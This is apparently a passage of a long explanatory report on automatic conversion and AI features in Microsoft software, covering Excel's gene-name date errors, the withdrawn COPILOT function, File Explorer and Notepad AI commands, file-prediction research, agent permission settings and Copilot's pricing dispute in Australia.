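The study got a lot of attention, and Ziemann's group later checked whether the errors had become rarer. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) screened 166,139 open-access genomics papers published between 2014 and 2020. They confirmed errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. The rate stayed between 28% and 33% every year, with no lasting fall after 2016.

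Most of the difference probably comes from the new sample, which covered many more journals, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the problem got worse. The new scripts also caught names that had turned into five-digit numbers such as 46267, but these explain less than half of the difference. They accounted for 15.7% of the affected files in a subset the researchers examined, and if the same was true of papers, leaving them out would lower the rate to about 26%.

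People disagree about how much harm the errors do. Abeysooriya and colleagues mention the argument that the errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions, but regard them as a symptom of relying on spreadsheets for datasets too large to check by eye. Ziemann and colleagues were more concerned about the effect on other scientists, who often reuse these files.

### Why people miss the change and can't always reverse it

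Excel gives no notice when it converts a name, and two dozen dates are easy to overlook in a list of thousands of genes. It converts text even when nobody types it, such as when someone pastes it or opens a plain data file. Sorting the column brings the dates to the top, but that only helps people who already suspect a problem. Some of the files in the 2016 study had errors in the first few lines, and their authors, reviewers and editors had apparently all missed them.

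Noticing the change immediately helps less in Excel than on a phone. Pressing Ctrl+Z does not undo the conversion, according to TechRepublic's *How to Control Data Conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*. Changing the cell's format to text afterward produces the five-digit number instead of the name. To prevent the conversion, the user has to format the cells as text before entering anything.

The original name may be impossible to recover from the cell. *Gene Updater*, which presents a repair tool, points out that "Mar-01" could have been either MARCH1 or MARC1. Other columns often identify the gene, for example by giving its position in the genome, but 166 of the 987 affected files in the 2016 study, about one in six, had no such information. Converting long numbers also destroys data. Excel keeps only 15 digits, so it replaces the last digit of a 16-digit card number with a zero.

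For most people, though, converting dates is useful. Someone who types "2-Mar" and "10-Apr" into an expenses sheet wants to sort them by date and count the days between them. If Excel kept both as text, "10-Apr" would sort first, because 1 comes before 2. Asking for confirmation every time would annoy millions of people who never type a gene name.

The offer threshold explains why one default can't suit everyone. An accountant's entry that looks like a date almost certainly is one, but a geneticist's SEPT2 is almost certainly a gene name. A wrong guess harms the geneticist far more than a right one helps the accountant. The scripts in the 2016 study recognized a gene list from five names in 20 rows. Excel could do better by checking neighbouring cells in a similar way and asking before it converts anything in a column that looks like a gene list.

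### Renaming the genes and adding a switch

In 2020, before Microsoft changed Excel's behavior, the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which approves the names of human genes, announced new names for genes that Excel had been converting to dates. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1.

Researchers take time to adopt new gene names, and older data still contain the old ones. In 2022, researchers were still finding errors in roughly 50 to 100 papers a month, according to *Gene Updater*. The committee's changes also didn't cover every species. When Abeysooriya and colleagues put gene names from animals, plants, fungi and other organisms into Excel, it converted 1,544 of them to dates.

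A gene name that Excel leaves unchanged in English may be converted to a date in another language. Abeysooriya and colleagues found AGO2 converted to August, probably by Excel running in Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and MEI1 converted to May, which is "mei" in Dutch. In one paper TAMM41 had become "Jan-41", apparently because January is "tammikuu" in Finnish.

Other spreadsheet programs show that conversion is a design choice. In the 2016 study, LibreOffice converted gene names and Google Sheets did not. By 2021, the reverse was true.

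Excel users had no way to turn the feature off at that time. A biologist asked how to do so on Microsoft's support forum in Xiao (2021), in *disable automatic text-to-date conversion in Excel*. Microsoft tried out a setting the following year and released it broadly in October 2023. Fifadra (2023), in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, lists four conversions that users can disable separately:

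- removing zeros from the start of a number;
- cutting long numbers to 15 digits;
- reading an E between digits as scientific notation;
- turning joined letters and digits, such as SEPT2, into a date.

Excel can also warn users before it converts values in a plain data file, and let them choose to open the file without conversion that one time.

All four conversions are still on by default, according to Microsoft's current help page, *Set automatic data conversions*. A geneticist therefore has to know about the problem, find the setting and switch it off. Colleagues who haven't done so can still damage the same data when they open it in a plain-text file.

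The date switch is also narrow. It stops Excel from converting JAN1, but Excel may still convert "JAN 1" and "JAN-1". Protein names such as jun-1 may therefore still be changed. Abeysooriya and colleagues found jun-1 converted to 31 May, presumably because Excel had calculated June minus one day. But the switch's narrowness also weakens the case for converting by default, because Microsoft could stop Excel from converting SEPT2 for everyone and still have it recognize dates typed with a space or a hyphen, which are probably much more common.

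Several users replied to Fifadra's announcement, saying that the setting didn't work. One reported that Excel had shortened some phone numbers and that their team had imported them into its customer database before anyone noticed. These complaints don't show how often the setting fails, since people it works for have little reason to post. Some may result from the setting's known limits. It doesn't apply while a macro, a small program inside a workbook, is running. It also stores entries as text, so Excel may not be able to calculate with them.

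### AI answers in cells

In August 2025, Microsoft began testing COPILOT, a function that put an AI model's answers into cells. Users typed it like any other formula. For example, =COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100) sent a column of customer comments to the model and labeled each one. The function could also summarize feedback, write product descriptions and make up sample data. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()*, its best use was sorting messy comments, because no ordinary Excel function can do that.

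Microsoft advised against using the function for:

- calculations, or anything else that has to be accurate or reproducible;
- looking up data in the workbook;
- questions that depend on information outside the cells supplied;
- recent events, since the model's knowledge stopped at June 2024;
- work with legal, regulatory or compliance implications, such as financial reports.

The list excludes much of what people use Excel for. Microsoft also warned that the function could return different answers to the same question when Excel recalculated the sheet. A user might check a column of labels and find them all correct, but some could later change without any edits. Microsoft recommended copying the results and pasting them back as fixed values. That also gives the user a natural moment to check them, but the function didn't require it.

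Nobody appears to have published a systematic measurement of the Copilot function's accuracy. Office Watch's *Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* confirmed a case from social media in which "sum the numbers above" produced a baffling 15, and adding the word "all" gave a very different answer. *Introducing Excel's new Copilot function*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, reports one correct list and one wrong one. These are a few hand-picked trials of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. They are weak evidence about current models, but they show why Microsoft told people to use SUM.

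Microsoft withdrew the COPILOT function on 14 September 2026, about a month after announcing the decision. Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) says the aim was to streamline Copilot in Excel, and directs users to the Copilot pane beside the sheet. Office Watch suspects the real reasons were running costs, fear of lawsuits over wrong answers, or security, but has no direct evidence. According to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, existing answers remain in a workbook until Excel recalculates their cells, which then show an error.

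Office Watch calls the Copilot pane a poor replacement. A formula stays visible in the workbook and updates when the data change, while a chat answer has to be read and pasted in by the user. Reading the answer before pasting it helps accuracy, but users can skip that step. Microsoft's examples for the pane include asking Copilot to classify comments and put the results in a new column.

The withdrawal isn't good evidence that users disliked the function, which never left testing. Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* reports that only members of two preview programmes could use it. They also needed a Copilot subscription and could run at most 100 calculations every ten minutes. Microsoft doesn't appear to have said how many people tried it.

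Google (2026) introduced Fill with Gemini, which completes a column in Google Sheets from the cells already filled in or from a written instruction. Google tested it against manual entry with 95 participants on a 100-cell task and promotes it as a way to save time. The time saved on filling cells has to be weighed against the time someone needs to find any wrong entries.

Newer models should make fewer such errors. WinFuture's *Excel* (2026) reports that Excel users gained access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Grumiaux's *Copilot dans Excel* (2026) reports that a few days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that AI models had not been good enough for Copilot to do complex work in Excel. Businesses had been paying for Copilot since November 2023.

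## AI commands and file prediction in file managers

Two months after Excel lost its COPILOT function, Microsoft was due to start removing eight Copilot commands from File Explorer, the Windows program for browsing files and folders. These commands ran only when users chose them, so they couldn't silently spoil anyone's work as Excel's date conversion can. Users still complained about AI commands in File Explorer, mainly because the commands crowded a menu that people open many times a day.

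### Two sets of AI commands in one menu

Right-clicking a file in File Explorer opens a menu of commands such as copy, rename and delete. In May 2025, Microsoft added an "AI actions" submenu there in a test version of Windows 11. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26200.5603 (Dev Channel)* (2025) describes four commands for pictures. One searched the web for similar images, two opened the Photos app to blur the background or erase an object, and one opened Paint to remove the background. According to Microsoft's *New experiences currently rolling out for Windows 11* (2025), the submenu began to reach ordinary users that October, along with a command that summarized documents for people with a Copilot licence.

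In September 2025, Microsoft separately released Copilot actions that worked only on files in OneDrive, its online storage service. Socha (2025) announced them for home subscribers in *Copilot can now help Microsoft 365 subscribers get more*. Subscribers could have Copilot summarize a document, turn it into a list of frequently asked questions, answer a question about it, or compare up to five files. Business users had the actions by December, switched on by default, according to Microsoft's *Use Copilot with OneDrive files in File Explorer and Activity Center*. Microsoft later added commands for images.

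| | Windows AI actions | OneDrive Copilot actions |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the right-click menu | "AI actions" submenu | "OneDrive" submenu |
| Commands | Visual search, blur background, erase objects, remove background; also summaries of documents in OneDrive and SharePoint | Summarize, create FAQ, ask a question, compare files, explain one or several images, compare images, extract text |
| What the user needed | Nothing extra for pictures; a subscription and Copilot licence for summaries | A paid Copilot plan and a file stored in OneDrive |
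| Where else to find the functions | Bing, Photos and Paint for the picture commands | The OneDrive activity center, opened from the taskbar, or "Ask Copilot" |

Press reports often confuse the two sets, and Microsoft's naming makes them easy to confuse. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2025) used the name "Copilot AI Actions" for commands that summarized OneDrive files and made FAQs from them. Mac users also got a Copilot command for OneDrive files in Apple's Finder between November 2025 and February 2026 (dates from Microsoft's *Copilot integration for OneDrive files in macOS Finder*).

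### Clutter, delay and detours

Neowin's *Microsoft bows to user demand and makes Windows 11's AI Actions optional* counted 18 entries in the menu for an image, excluding the row of icons at the top. The equivalent menu in one version of Linux had ten. Neowin also objected that the AI actions only sent people to programs they could already open through "Open with" in the same menu. That is a fair criticism of the picture commands, which save a few clicks at most, but not of the summaries, which people could read without opening the document.

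Windows Central's *Windows 11's File Explorer will no longer show AI actions* reports that the AI actions submenu appeared for every file, including those that none of its commands could handle. People could switch off the individual commands in Settings, but the empty submenu stayed.

Even a command that runs only when clicked has an offer threshold, because everyone who opens the menu has to read past it. Suppose an extra entry adds a twentieth of a second to each reading and saves 5 seconds when the user wants it. It is then worth including if people want it more than about once in every hundred times they open the menu. An empty submenu is never worth including, because it saves no time. Average use can also mislead, because one person may summarize files daily while a colleague never does, so it makes sense to let each user decide whether to show the command.

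In December 2025, Microsoft released a test version that hid the submenu when it was empty or the user had switched off all its commands. OSnews welcomed the change but wanted a proper way to edit the whole menu.

An update to the Copilot app had added another entry, "Ask Copilot", to the Windows 11 context menus. Neowin's *Microsoft updates Windows 11 context menus* called the menus "slow, cluttered, and confusing" and said the new entry made them worse. Windows Report's *Microsoft now stuffs Copilot into Windows 11 context menus* told readers how to remove it by editing the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. In *Help requested*, a forum user, x4138, described uninstalling Copilot by several methods, only for the menu entries to return.

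These complaints come from technology journalists and people who post on forums, and both groups probably care more about menus than most Windows users do. But two readers who commented on Socha's announcement asked for wider access to the AI commands, one for people sharing a family subscription and the other for business accounts. Microsoft does not appear to have published how often people used the commands.

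### The new menu and "Ask Copilot"

In August 2026, Microsoft's *Improving File Explorer & Context Menu* acknowledged that the menu had become "cluttered and sluggish" and introduced a faster version for testers. It also explained that each program that adds its own options can give Windows more work to do whenever the menu opens. An unwanted entry may therefore delay even a user who never reads it.

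The new menu has a "Customize menu" entry at the bottom that lets users turn built-in commands on or off, choose which other programs' commands appear, and restore much of the Windows 10 layout. Bowden (2026) reported on 28 October, in *Windows 11 KB5127936 update is now available with overhauled context menus*, that an optional update included the new menu. It then became part of the November update for ordinary users, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11 gets 11 notable changes this November*, but Microsoft is releasing it gradually, so some PCs may not have it yet.

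In October, Microsoft announced that it would remove the eight OneDrive commands from the right-click menu. *Microsoft recula con la IA en Windows 11* (Miranda, 2026) reports that the removal was scheduled for mid-November to December 2026 and describes it as part of a retreat from AI in Windows, following Microsoft's promise in March to reduce its Copilot buttons. Microsoft described the removal as simplification. By early December, the company does not appear to have confirmed that it was complete.

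"Ask Copilot" has replaced eight Copilot commands in File Explorer, but "retreat" overstates the change, because the old commands are still in the OneDrive activity center and the replacement works for more people. Topedia Blog's *"Ask Copilot" replaces Copilot actions in Windows File Explorer* (2026) explains that the old commands needed a paid Copilot plan and a file synced with OneDrive, whereas "Ask Copilot" also works for people on the basic plan and for files stored only on the PC, though the user must install the Copilot app. The old commands were in the OneDrive submenu, so removing them hardly shortens the main list.

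"Ask Copilot" opens a new conversation with the file attached and a proposed request that the user can edit. This is slower than choosing "Summarize" if the user only wants a summary, but it suits requests that aren't in a menu. If the file isn't already synced, Copilot also uploads a copy to the user's OneDrive. Copilot displays a notice, but someone who deliberately keeps tax records off the internet might not expect a right-click to upload them.

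The removal also doesn't show that people disliked these eight commands in particular. TechRadar's *This is how Linux goes mainstream* reported an angry reaction on social media the same week, but people were reacting to a Microsoft executive's statement that AI was helping the Windows design team.

### Predicting which file comes next

An AI command in the right-click menu is useful only once the user has found the file. Finding it is a chore in itself, and software can help because people reopen the same files again and again. Stephen Fitchett and Andy Cockburn of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand designed a method for this in *AccessRank* (2012). It scores each file on the evidence that the user will want it next:

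score = M^α × C^(1/α) × T

M measures how often the user has opened this file straight after the one just opened. C combines frequency and recency by counting every past opening but giving older ones less weight. T makes a small adjustment for the time of day and the day of the week. The number α sets the balance between M and C.

Suppose a user has just opened a budget. They have opened it nine times before, and on four of those occasions they opened a set of slides next. AccessRank adds one to both counts so that a file with no history isn't ruled out, so M for the slides is (4 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.5. The user has never opened a file of notes right after the budget, so its M is 0.1. But they have opened the notes more often lately, so C is 4 for the notes and 2 for the slides. If α and T are both 1, the slides score 1.0 and the notes 0.4, whereas a list of recent files would have put the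 notes first.

AccessRank also keeps its predictions fairly stable, unlike the suggestion bar on a phone keyboard. A new file replaces one already on the list only if it ranks higher by a clear margin. This makes the predictions slightly less accurate, but it helps people remember where things are.

Fitchett and Cockburn then worked with Carl Gutwin of the University of Saskatchewan to test ways of showing such predictions inside a file browser (*Improving Navigation-Based File Retrieval*, 2013). *Icon Highlights* marked the files and folders the user was most likely to open. *Hover Menus* gave shortcuts to likely items deeper inside a folder. *Search Directed Navigation* let the user type part of a file's name and then highlighted the folders leading to it, so that people would learn the route. All three reduced retrieval times in the laboratory, and participants preferred them to an ordinary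 file browser.

Laboratory tasks can't show whether a program will predict people's real work. The same researchers therefore built two of the techniques into a plug-in for the Mac's Finder and had people use it on their own files (*Finder Highlights*, 2014). Icon Highlights also significantly reduced retrieval times in this study. The search technique helped those who used it, but many people never adopted it. This is understandable, because highlights appear automatically, while the search technique requires a new habit.

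Google applied the same idea in Drive, its online storage service. Drive's Quick Access feature shows a row of documents at the top of the home screen, chosen by a neural network trained on how people had used their files. In *Quick Access* (2017), Sandeep Tata and colleagues at Google report, from the company's own measurements, that users found documents in half the time earlier methods took. If the figure covers only documents opened from the row, it overstates the average saving, because it leaves out the times when the prediction was wrong and people lost a little time checking the row.

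Suggesting a parent folder can save more clicks than suggesting the folder most likely to contain the file. *Fewer Clicks and Less Frustration* (Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich, 2006) describes FolderPredictor, which chose the folders that Windows offered when someone opened or saved a file and tried to minimize the expected number of clicks. Suppose a file is equally likely to be in any of three subfolders of "Project". Starting in one of the subfolders takes no clicks a third of the time and two clicks otherwise (up to "Project", then down again), or 1.33 on average. Starting in "Project" always takes one click, so it is the better suggestion even though the file is never directly in that folder. On average, FolderPredictor halved the number of clicks needed to reach a file.

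### Why people open folders instead of searching

Good search engines don't make these features unnecessary, because people still find files mostly by going through folders. *Improved Search Engines and Navigation Preference in Personal Information Management* (2008), by Ofer Bergman of Bar-Ilan University and several colleagues, surveyed Windows and Mac users with older and newer search software. People estimated that they went through folders for 56–68% of retrievals and used search for only 4–15%. Better search engines made little consistent difference, and people searched mainly when they had forgotten where a file was.

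Those percentages are people's own estimates, and the email-drafting experiment showed that people can misjudge their own behaviour. But Fitchett and Cockburn later recorded what people did on their computers and also found that people used search as a last resort.

Opening folders works well enough that people have little reason to change how they find files. In *The Effect of Folder Structure on Personal File Navigation* (2010), Bergman and colleagues asked 296 people to retrieve their own files, 1,131 in total. Participants found 94% of the files, taking about 15 seconds on average. These files were in active use, so the success rate would probably be lower for files that people hadn't opened in years.

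Navigation may also take less thought. In a 2013 experiment by Bergman, Tene-Rubinstein and Shalom, people heard a list of words, retrieved a file, and tried to recall the words. They remembered more words after going through folders than after searching. Bergman explains that searching requires language, because the user has to think of a search term, while navigation relies more on a sense of place. A brain-scanning study, *Navigating through digital folders uses the same brain structures as real world navigation* (Benn, Bergman and colleagues, 2015), supports this account, although brain activity alone can't show why people prefer one method.

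People who grew up with search may find folders less appealing. *File Not Found*, an article by Monica Chin in The Verge (2021), quotes professors whose students didn't know what a folder was or where they had saved their work. Such reports don't establish how common this is. Most research on navigation also predates assistants that can find a file from a loose description. People who already know where a file is would still gain little from describing it to Copilot.

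People use folders to plan projects as well as to find files. *Don't Take My Folders Away!* (2005), by William Jones and colleagues at the University of Washington, examined how people organized projects such as planning a wedding. Subfolders often matched the parts of the project, so they recorded how the owner had divided the work. Someone who creates an empty "Caterers" folder has already done some planning.

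### Software that moves files

Predictions that only highlight an icon leave the user's folder structure unchanged, so the user can ignore a wrong one and find the file in its usual place. Automatic filing changes that structure, and its mistakes are harder to deal with. The user may not discover that a file is missing from its usual place until months later, when they have forgotten the tidying and can no longer reverse it with Ctrl+Z. Other people who share the folder may not know that the file has moved.

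These invented figures show how highlighting differs from automatic filing. If a highlight saves 5 seconds when it is right and distracts for 0.3 seconds when it is wrong, it saves time overall as long as it is right more than about 6% of the time. Suppose automatic filing saves 10 seconds per file, but a misplaced file takes five minutes to find. The software must then be right about 97% of the time to break even. At 97%, it would misplace 15 files out of 500, and finding them would take 75 minutes, compared with about 81 minutes saved on the rest. This assumes that every misplaced file can be found, and the gain would disappear if someone couldn't find a file they needed for a deadline.

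Renaming has similar risks. "Invoice March" is clearer than "scan0047", but a user who searches for the scan number won't find the file, and links to the old name in other documents may stop working.

Software does much less guessing when users write the rules. Hazel, a Mac program, watches chosen folders and moves or renames files that meet conditions the user has set. For example, it can put every PDF from a particular bank into "Statements". It can still misfile an unusual document, but the user knows the rule and has some idea where to look. Apple's Stacks feature groups files on the Mac's desktop by type or date without moving them, and switching it off brings back the old view.

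User studies of automatic filing are scarce, and the best one tested suggestions. In *KondoCloud* (2021), Will Brackenbury and colleagues first watched 69 people organize their own Google Drive files for half an hour. Participants often moved related files into new subfolders and deleted many files. The researchers then built a file browser, assuming that people want to treat similar files alike. When a user moved or deleted one file, the browser recommended doing the same with similar ones.

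Another 62 people used this browser, some with recommendations and some without. About half of those who saw recommendations accepted a fair number of them, and a few accepted nearly all. People who saw recommendations generally thought the feature made them more efficient, and they were more likely to delete related files from different folders. Those who saw none carried out about a third of the actions the browser would have recommended. The other two-thirds may have been useful actions they hadn't thought of, or ones they would have rejected. Since many participants accepted few recommendations or none, a program that made all these changes automatically would have reorganized many files against their owners' wishes.

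### File agents and their permission settings

Agents can now complete a whole task from one instruction, such as "tidy my downloads". Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent available in preview in 2026, creates documents, sends email, schedules meetings and manages files. *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (Brink, 2026) explains when Cowork needs the user's permission.

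| Action | What Cowork does |
|---|---|
| Writing a file | Asks first, by default |
| Deleting a file or modifying cloud storage | Always asks, or hands control back to the user |
| Opening browser tabs, taking screenshots, using web pages | Can act unasked if the user allows it |

This order makes sense, because a stray browser tab takes a second to close and a deleted file may be gone for good. But the list doesn't mention moving or renaming a file on the PC. Permission to write files may cover both, and an unnoticed wrong move can cause as much trouble as a deletion.

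It is harder for an AI agent to ask for approval well when it is moving 500 files than when it is moving one. At 2 seconds per question, approving every move would take nearly 17 minutes. A single question about the whole batch is quick to answer, but it protects users only if they check the moves in it. A list of proposed moves, with the doubtful ones at the top, would be a reasonable compromise, and the agent could keep a record so that the moves can be undone.

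Microsoft is also extending Copilot in the web version of OneDrive. In *Improved capabilities for files with Copilot in OneDrive Web*, Microsoft says users can ask it in ordinary language to "act on their files and folders". Most of the examples involve summarizing, comparing or creating documents, none of which moves existing files.

Approval wouldn't prevent every accident, since the user may approve a sensible plan that the agent then carries out badly. In July 2025, Ars Technica reported on a product manager who had asked Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, and the agent didn't check. When a command moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, Windows can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last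 was left. The agent could have prevented the loss by checking that the folder existed, or by copying the files and deleting the originals only after confirming that the copies were there.

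## AI writing tools in Notepad and Word

Microsoft also added AI commands to Notepad, the plain text editor that comes with Windows. Most of them sat behind a single button, so they took up much less room than the ones in File Explorer's menu, but people objected to that button too. For decades, Notepad did little more than open, edit and save unformatted text. People use it to write quick notes, change settings files and strip the formatting from pasted text.

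### Rewrite, Summarize and Write

Rewrite came first, in a test version in November 2024. Microsoft's *New AI experiences for Paint and Notepad begin rolling out* (2024) explains that the user selects text, picks Rewrite, and gets three new versions to choose from. The user can also ask for a different length, tone or format, and return to an earlier version.

Two more commands followed in 2025. Summarize condenses the selected text to one of three lengths. Write produces a draft from an instruction, such as a request for a friendly reminder email, and can use selected text as a starting point. The draft appears in the document but stays only if the user clicks "Keep Text."

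At first, Microsoft's servers did all the processing. In September 2025, Microsoft began testing processing on the PC itself for Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip designed to run AI models. This method works without an internet connection, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11 Notepad will soon let you generate text*. The table compares the two methods.

| | On Microsoft's servers | On the user's PC |
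|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | A Microsoft account and AI credits | A Copilot+ PC |
| Monthly limit | Up to 15 credits free, 60 with a home Microsoft 365 subscription | No credits needed |
| Does the text leave the PC? | Yes | No |
| Language | Tested mainly in English | English only at launch |

Pureinfotech, a site that publishes Windows guides, lists the free allowance as 15 credits a month, enough for about one request every two days if each request uses one credit. At first, users in six countries started with 50 credits, while in six others only subscribers could use Rewrite, according to Microsoft's *Use Rewrite in Notepad to enhance your writing with AI*.

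It isn't clear whether the second method still works without an account. Microsoft's *Paint, Snipping Tool, and Notepad app updates begin rolling out* (2025) said that people could use it without signing in. Two months later, Grochocki (2025), the manager who had also signed the first post, told users in *Notepad update begins rolling out to Windows Insiders* to sign in for all three commands and made no exception for Copilot+ PCs.

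### Why people objected

Pureinfotech reports that some users find the tools unnecessary because Notepad is "supposed to be a simple text editor". That preference is reasonable, since an editor with few features is easy to learn and unlikely to do anything surprising, and people who want more can open Word.

AI is only part of what has made Notepad less simple. Grochocki's post also announced tables, and Microsoft's *Notepad and Paint updates begin rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2026) added strikethrough and nested lists. Rewrite's keyboard shortcut changed from Ctrl+I to Ctrl+D, presumably because Notepad had gained formatting and Ctrl+I normally makes text italic. Someone who misses the old Notepad would still miss it without the AI commands. Complaints about bloat aren't always about speed, either. Microsoft reported that the update that introduced Rewrite cut Notepad's launch time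 by more than 35% for most users.

The privacy objection depends on whether the text is processed online or on the PC. Microsoft states on its help page that the online service processes the text the user has selected and doesn't store it afterwards. The fear that Notepad now sends Microsoft everything people type goes well beyond this description. But Microsoft also says there that Write takes the "surrounding context" into account, so it may use more than the selection. That matters to someone who keeps passwords or a client's details in the same file, and they have to rely on Microsoft's account of what happens on its servers. Processing the text on the PC answers this objection, but only for people with a suitable PC.

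Another objection is to the credits, since Notepad comes with Windows and its older functions have no monthly allowance. When subscribers run out of credits, Microsoft directs them to a more expensive subscription, so the AI button is partly an advertisement for it.

Microsoft says it included the tools to help people refine, shorten and draft text more efficiently. Pasting a paragraph into a chatbot and copying the answer back might take 15 seconds, and a command inside Notepad saves most of that time. Many of the UK students surveyed about academic writing used AI to check or rephrase their own text, which is close to what Rewrite does. People who write in Notepad may want that help as much as people who write in Word, or they may have chosen Notepad to avoid it.

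### From "Copilot" to "Writing tools"

In November 2025, Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows at Microsoft, posted that Windows was becoming an "agentic OS", an operating system in which AI agents do some of the work. Windows Central's *You won*, published in January 2026, reports that the post drew thousands of replies, overwhelmingly negative. It also cites unnamed sources who said Microsoft was reviewing the Copilot features in Notepad and Paint and had paused work on new Copilot buttons for the programs that come with Windows.

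Davuluri announced the change of direction on 20 March. Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026) promised to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Notepad, Photos, Widgets and Snipping Tool, the Windows screenshot program. An entry point is a place where a user can open a feature, such as a button or menu item, so Microsoft could keep the promise by removing a button while keeping the feature it opened.

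In April, testers received a version of Notepad with a pen icon in place of the Copilot logo and a menu called "Writing tools". The menu "maintains the same functionality as before", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft finally begins removing Copilot from Notepad on Windows 11*. Microsoft also renamed the settings section that contains the off switch from "AI features" to "Advanced features". Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding in Notepad for Windows 11 for everyone* (2026) reports that the new label had reached people outside the test programme by 26 April.

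Neowin's *Microsoft isn't removing Copilot from Windows 11, it's just renaming it* describes complaints from users who felt cheated because they had expected Microsoft to remove the AI itself, but it also points out that Microsoft had never promised this. The March wording didn't commit Microsoft to removing any function, but someone who had complained about AI in a text editor could easily have read it as agreement.

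Microsoft went further with Snipping Tool. Windows Latest's *Microsoft removes the Copilot branding throughout Notepad* (2026) reports that the company removed the app's Copilot button, which users had never been able to switch off. Microsoft may have treated the two apps differently because Snipping Tool's "Ask Copilot" button passed a screenshot to an assistant that people could open anyway, while Notepad's menu had functions of its own.

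Microsoft published its next official progress report, *Windows quality* (2026), on 31 July. In it, Davuluri wrote that the company had been "simplifying AI throughout the OS", starting with the built-in programs, and that the year's improvements would begin to reach more PCs in the autumn. The report didn't mention Notepad. In November, *Microsoft Releases November Preview Updates for Windows 11* (Giret, 2026) reported that a new Windows Search had arrived. Microsoft doesn't appear to have changed Notepad's writing tools again by early December.

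### How many people disliked the tools?

Microsoft's retreat is good evidence that the company took the criticism seriously, but much weaker evidence of what most Notepad users wanted. Windows has hundreds of millions of users. If 10,000 people out of 500 million had replied angrily to Davuluri's post, they would have been one user in 50,000. The March announcement was addressed to Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* cites critics including Gergely Orosz, a software engineer who noticed growing frustration among developers. Like the critics of File Explorer's menu, these people probably care more about such details than most users do.

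A few of them have built or used replacements. Allan (2026), in *Fed up with Microsoft bloating Notepad?*, describes TinyRetroPad, a 2.5-kilobyte editor by a former Microsoft engineer. It comes with a promise of "no telemetry", meaning that it doesn't send data about its users. It appeared after Microsoft renamed the Copilot menu, so the rename didn't end the criticism. However, one engineer's project can't show how many people share the complaint.

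Users who say nothing about the tools don't necessarily approve of them, because people who dislike a button can ignore it. Usage figures would help, but Microsoft gave none for Notepad's tools in its March or July posts. A count of clicks would also include people who tried Rewrite once out of curiosity, and the credit limit would hold the count down for people who like it. The share of rewrites that users keep and the share of users who come back a month later would be more informative. Even then, use can overstate preference, as it did in the experiment that offered people a chatbot for small tasks.

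Microsoft could tell fairly well from its own usage records whether the Copilot name had been putting people off. The functions stayed the same when the label changed, so a lasting rise in use afterwards would suggest that it had. A fall would be harder to interpret, since some people may have looked for the old logo and not found it.

General polls, such as the AP-NORC one on AI and emails, don't show whether people want AI writing tools in Notepad either, though they do show that many people outside the technology forums accept some help with writing. A survey to answer that question would need a random sample of Notepad users, including those who have never opened the AI menu. It would also have to ask separately about the function, the button and the account requirement, because someone might like Rewrite but resent having to sign in to a text editor.

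### Copilot in Word

The objection that AI doesn't fit the program's purpose is weaker for Word, which has always had tools for checking and improving text. Copilot opens from a toolbar button and answers questions in a pane beside the document. It can also write a draft into the page or rework a selected passage. Users can turn it off by clearing the "Enable Copilot" box in Word's options. Excel and PowerPoint have separate boxes, so users who don't want Copilot in any of the three must clear the box in each.

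Some Word users lost access to Copilot in the app in April 2026, the same month Notepad lost its Copilot logo, but for a different reason. Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users* told staff and students that from 15 April they would need a paid licence to use Copilot inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. Until then, they could open Copilot Chat, the version that doesn't require that licence, in those programs.

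People without a licence kept the chat on the web and Copilot in Outlook, and they could still create documents by chatting with Word, Excel and PowerPoint "agents" in the separate Copilot app. But they could no longer ask for help in the document they had open. Microsoft introduced the labels "Copilot Chat (Basic)" and "M365 Copilot (Premium)" to distinguish users without a licence from those with one.

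Microsoft dropped the Copilot name from Notepad but kept the functions. In Word, it began charging for the functions, which are still called Copilot. Fewer Copilot buttons therefore did not mean that Microsoft was abandoning the tools in either app. It presumably expected some organizations to value Copilot inside Word enough to pay for it, or wanted to spend less on running it for those that would not.

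Microsoft is now adding Office to its Copilot app, after building Copilot into Word. Its October 2026 blog post, *Introducing Office in the new Microsoft Copilot app*, treats Office as the product that defined work in the PC era and Copilot as its equivalent for the AI era.

### The dispute over Copilot's price

Home subscribers to Microsoft 365 began paying for Copilot whether or not they used it. Microsoft added it to the Personal and Family plans in Australia on 31 October 2024 and in the rest of the world the following January. The yearly price in Australia rose from A$109 to A$159 for Personal and from A$139 to A$179 for Family.

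Subscribers could avoid both Copilot and the increase by moving to a "Classic" plan, which kept their old plan's features and price. In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to court, accusing it of deliberately hiding this option from about 2.7 million customers to keep more of them on the expensive plan. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft had sent these customers two emails and published a blog post, none of which mentioned the Classic plan. Customers could find it only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

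If all 2.7 million customers renewed once at the higher price, they paid between A$108 million and A$135 million more in total. The maximum penalty for each breach is at least A$50 million and can be three times the benefit Microsoft gained.

Complaints on Reddit and reports from consumers helped the ACCC discover the Classic plan. They were useful because the regulator first needed to know whether a cheaper plan existed, but such complaints don't reliably show how many people dislike Copilot.

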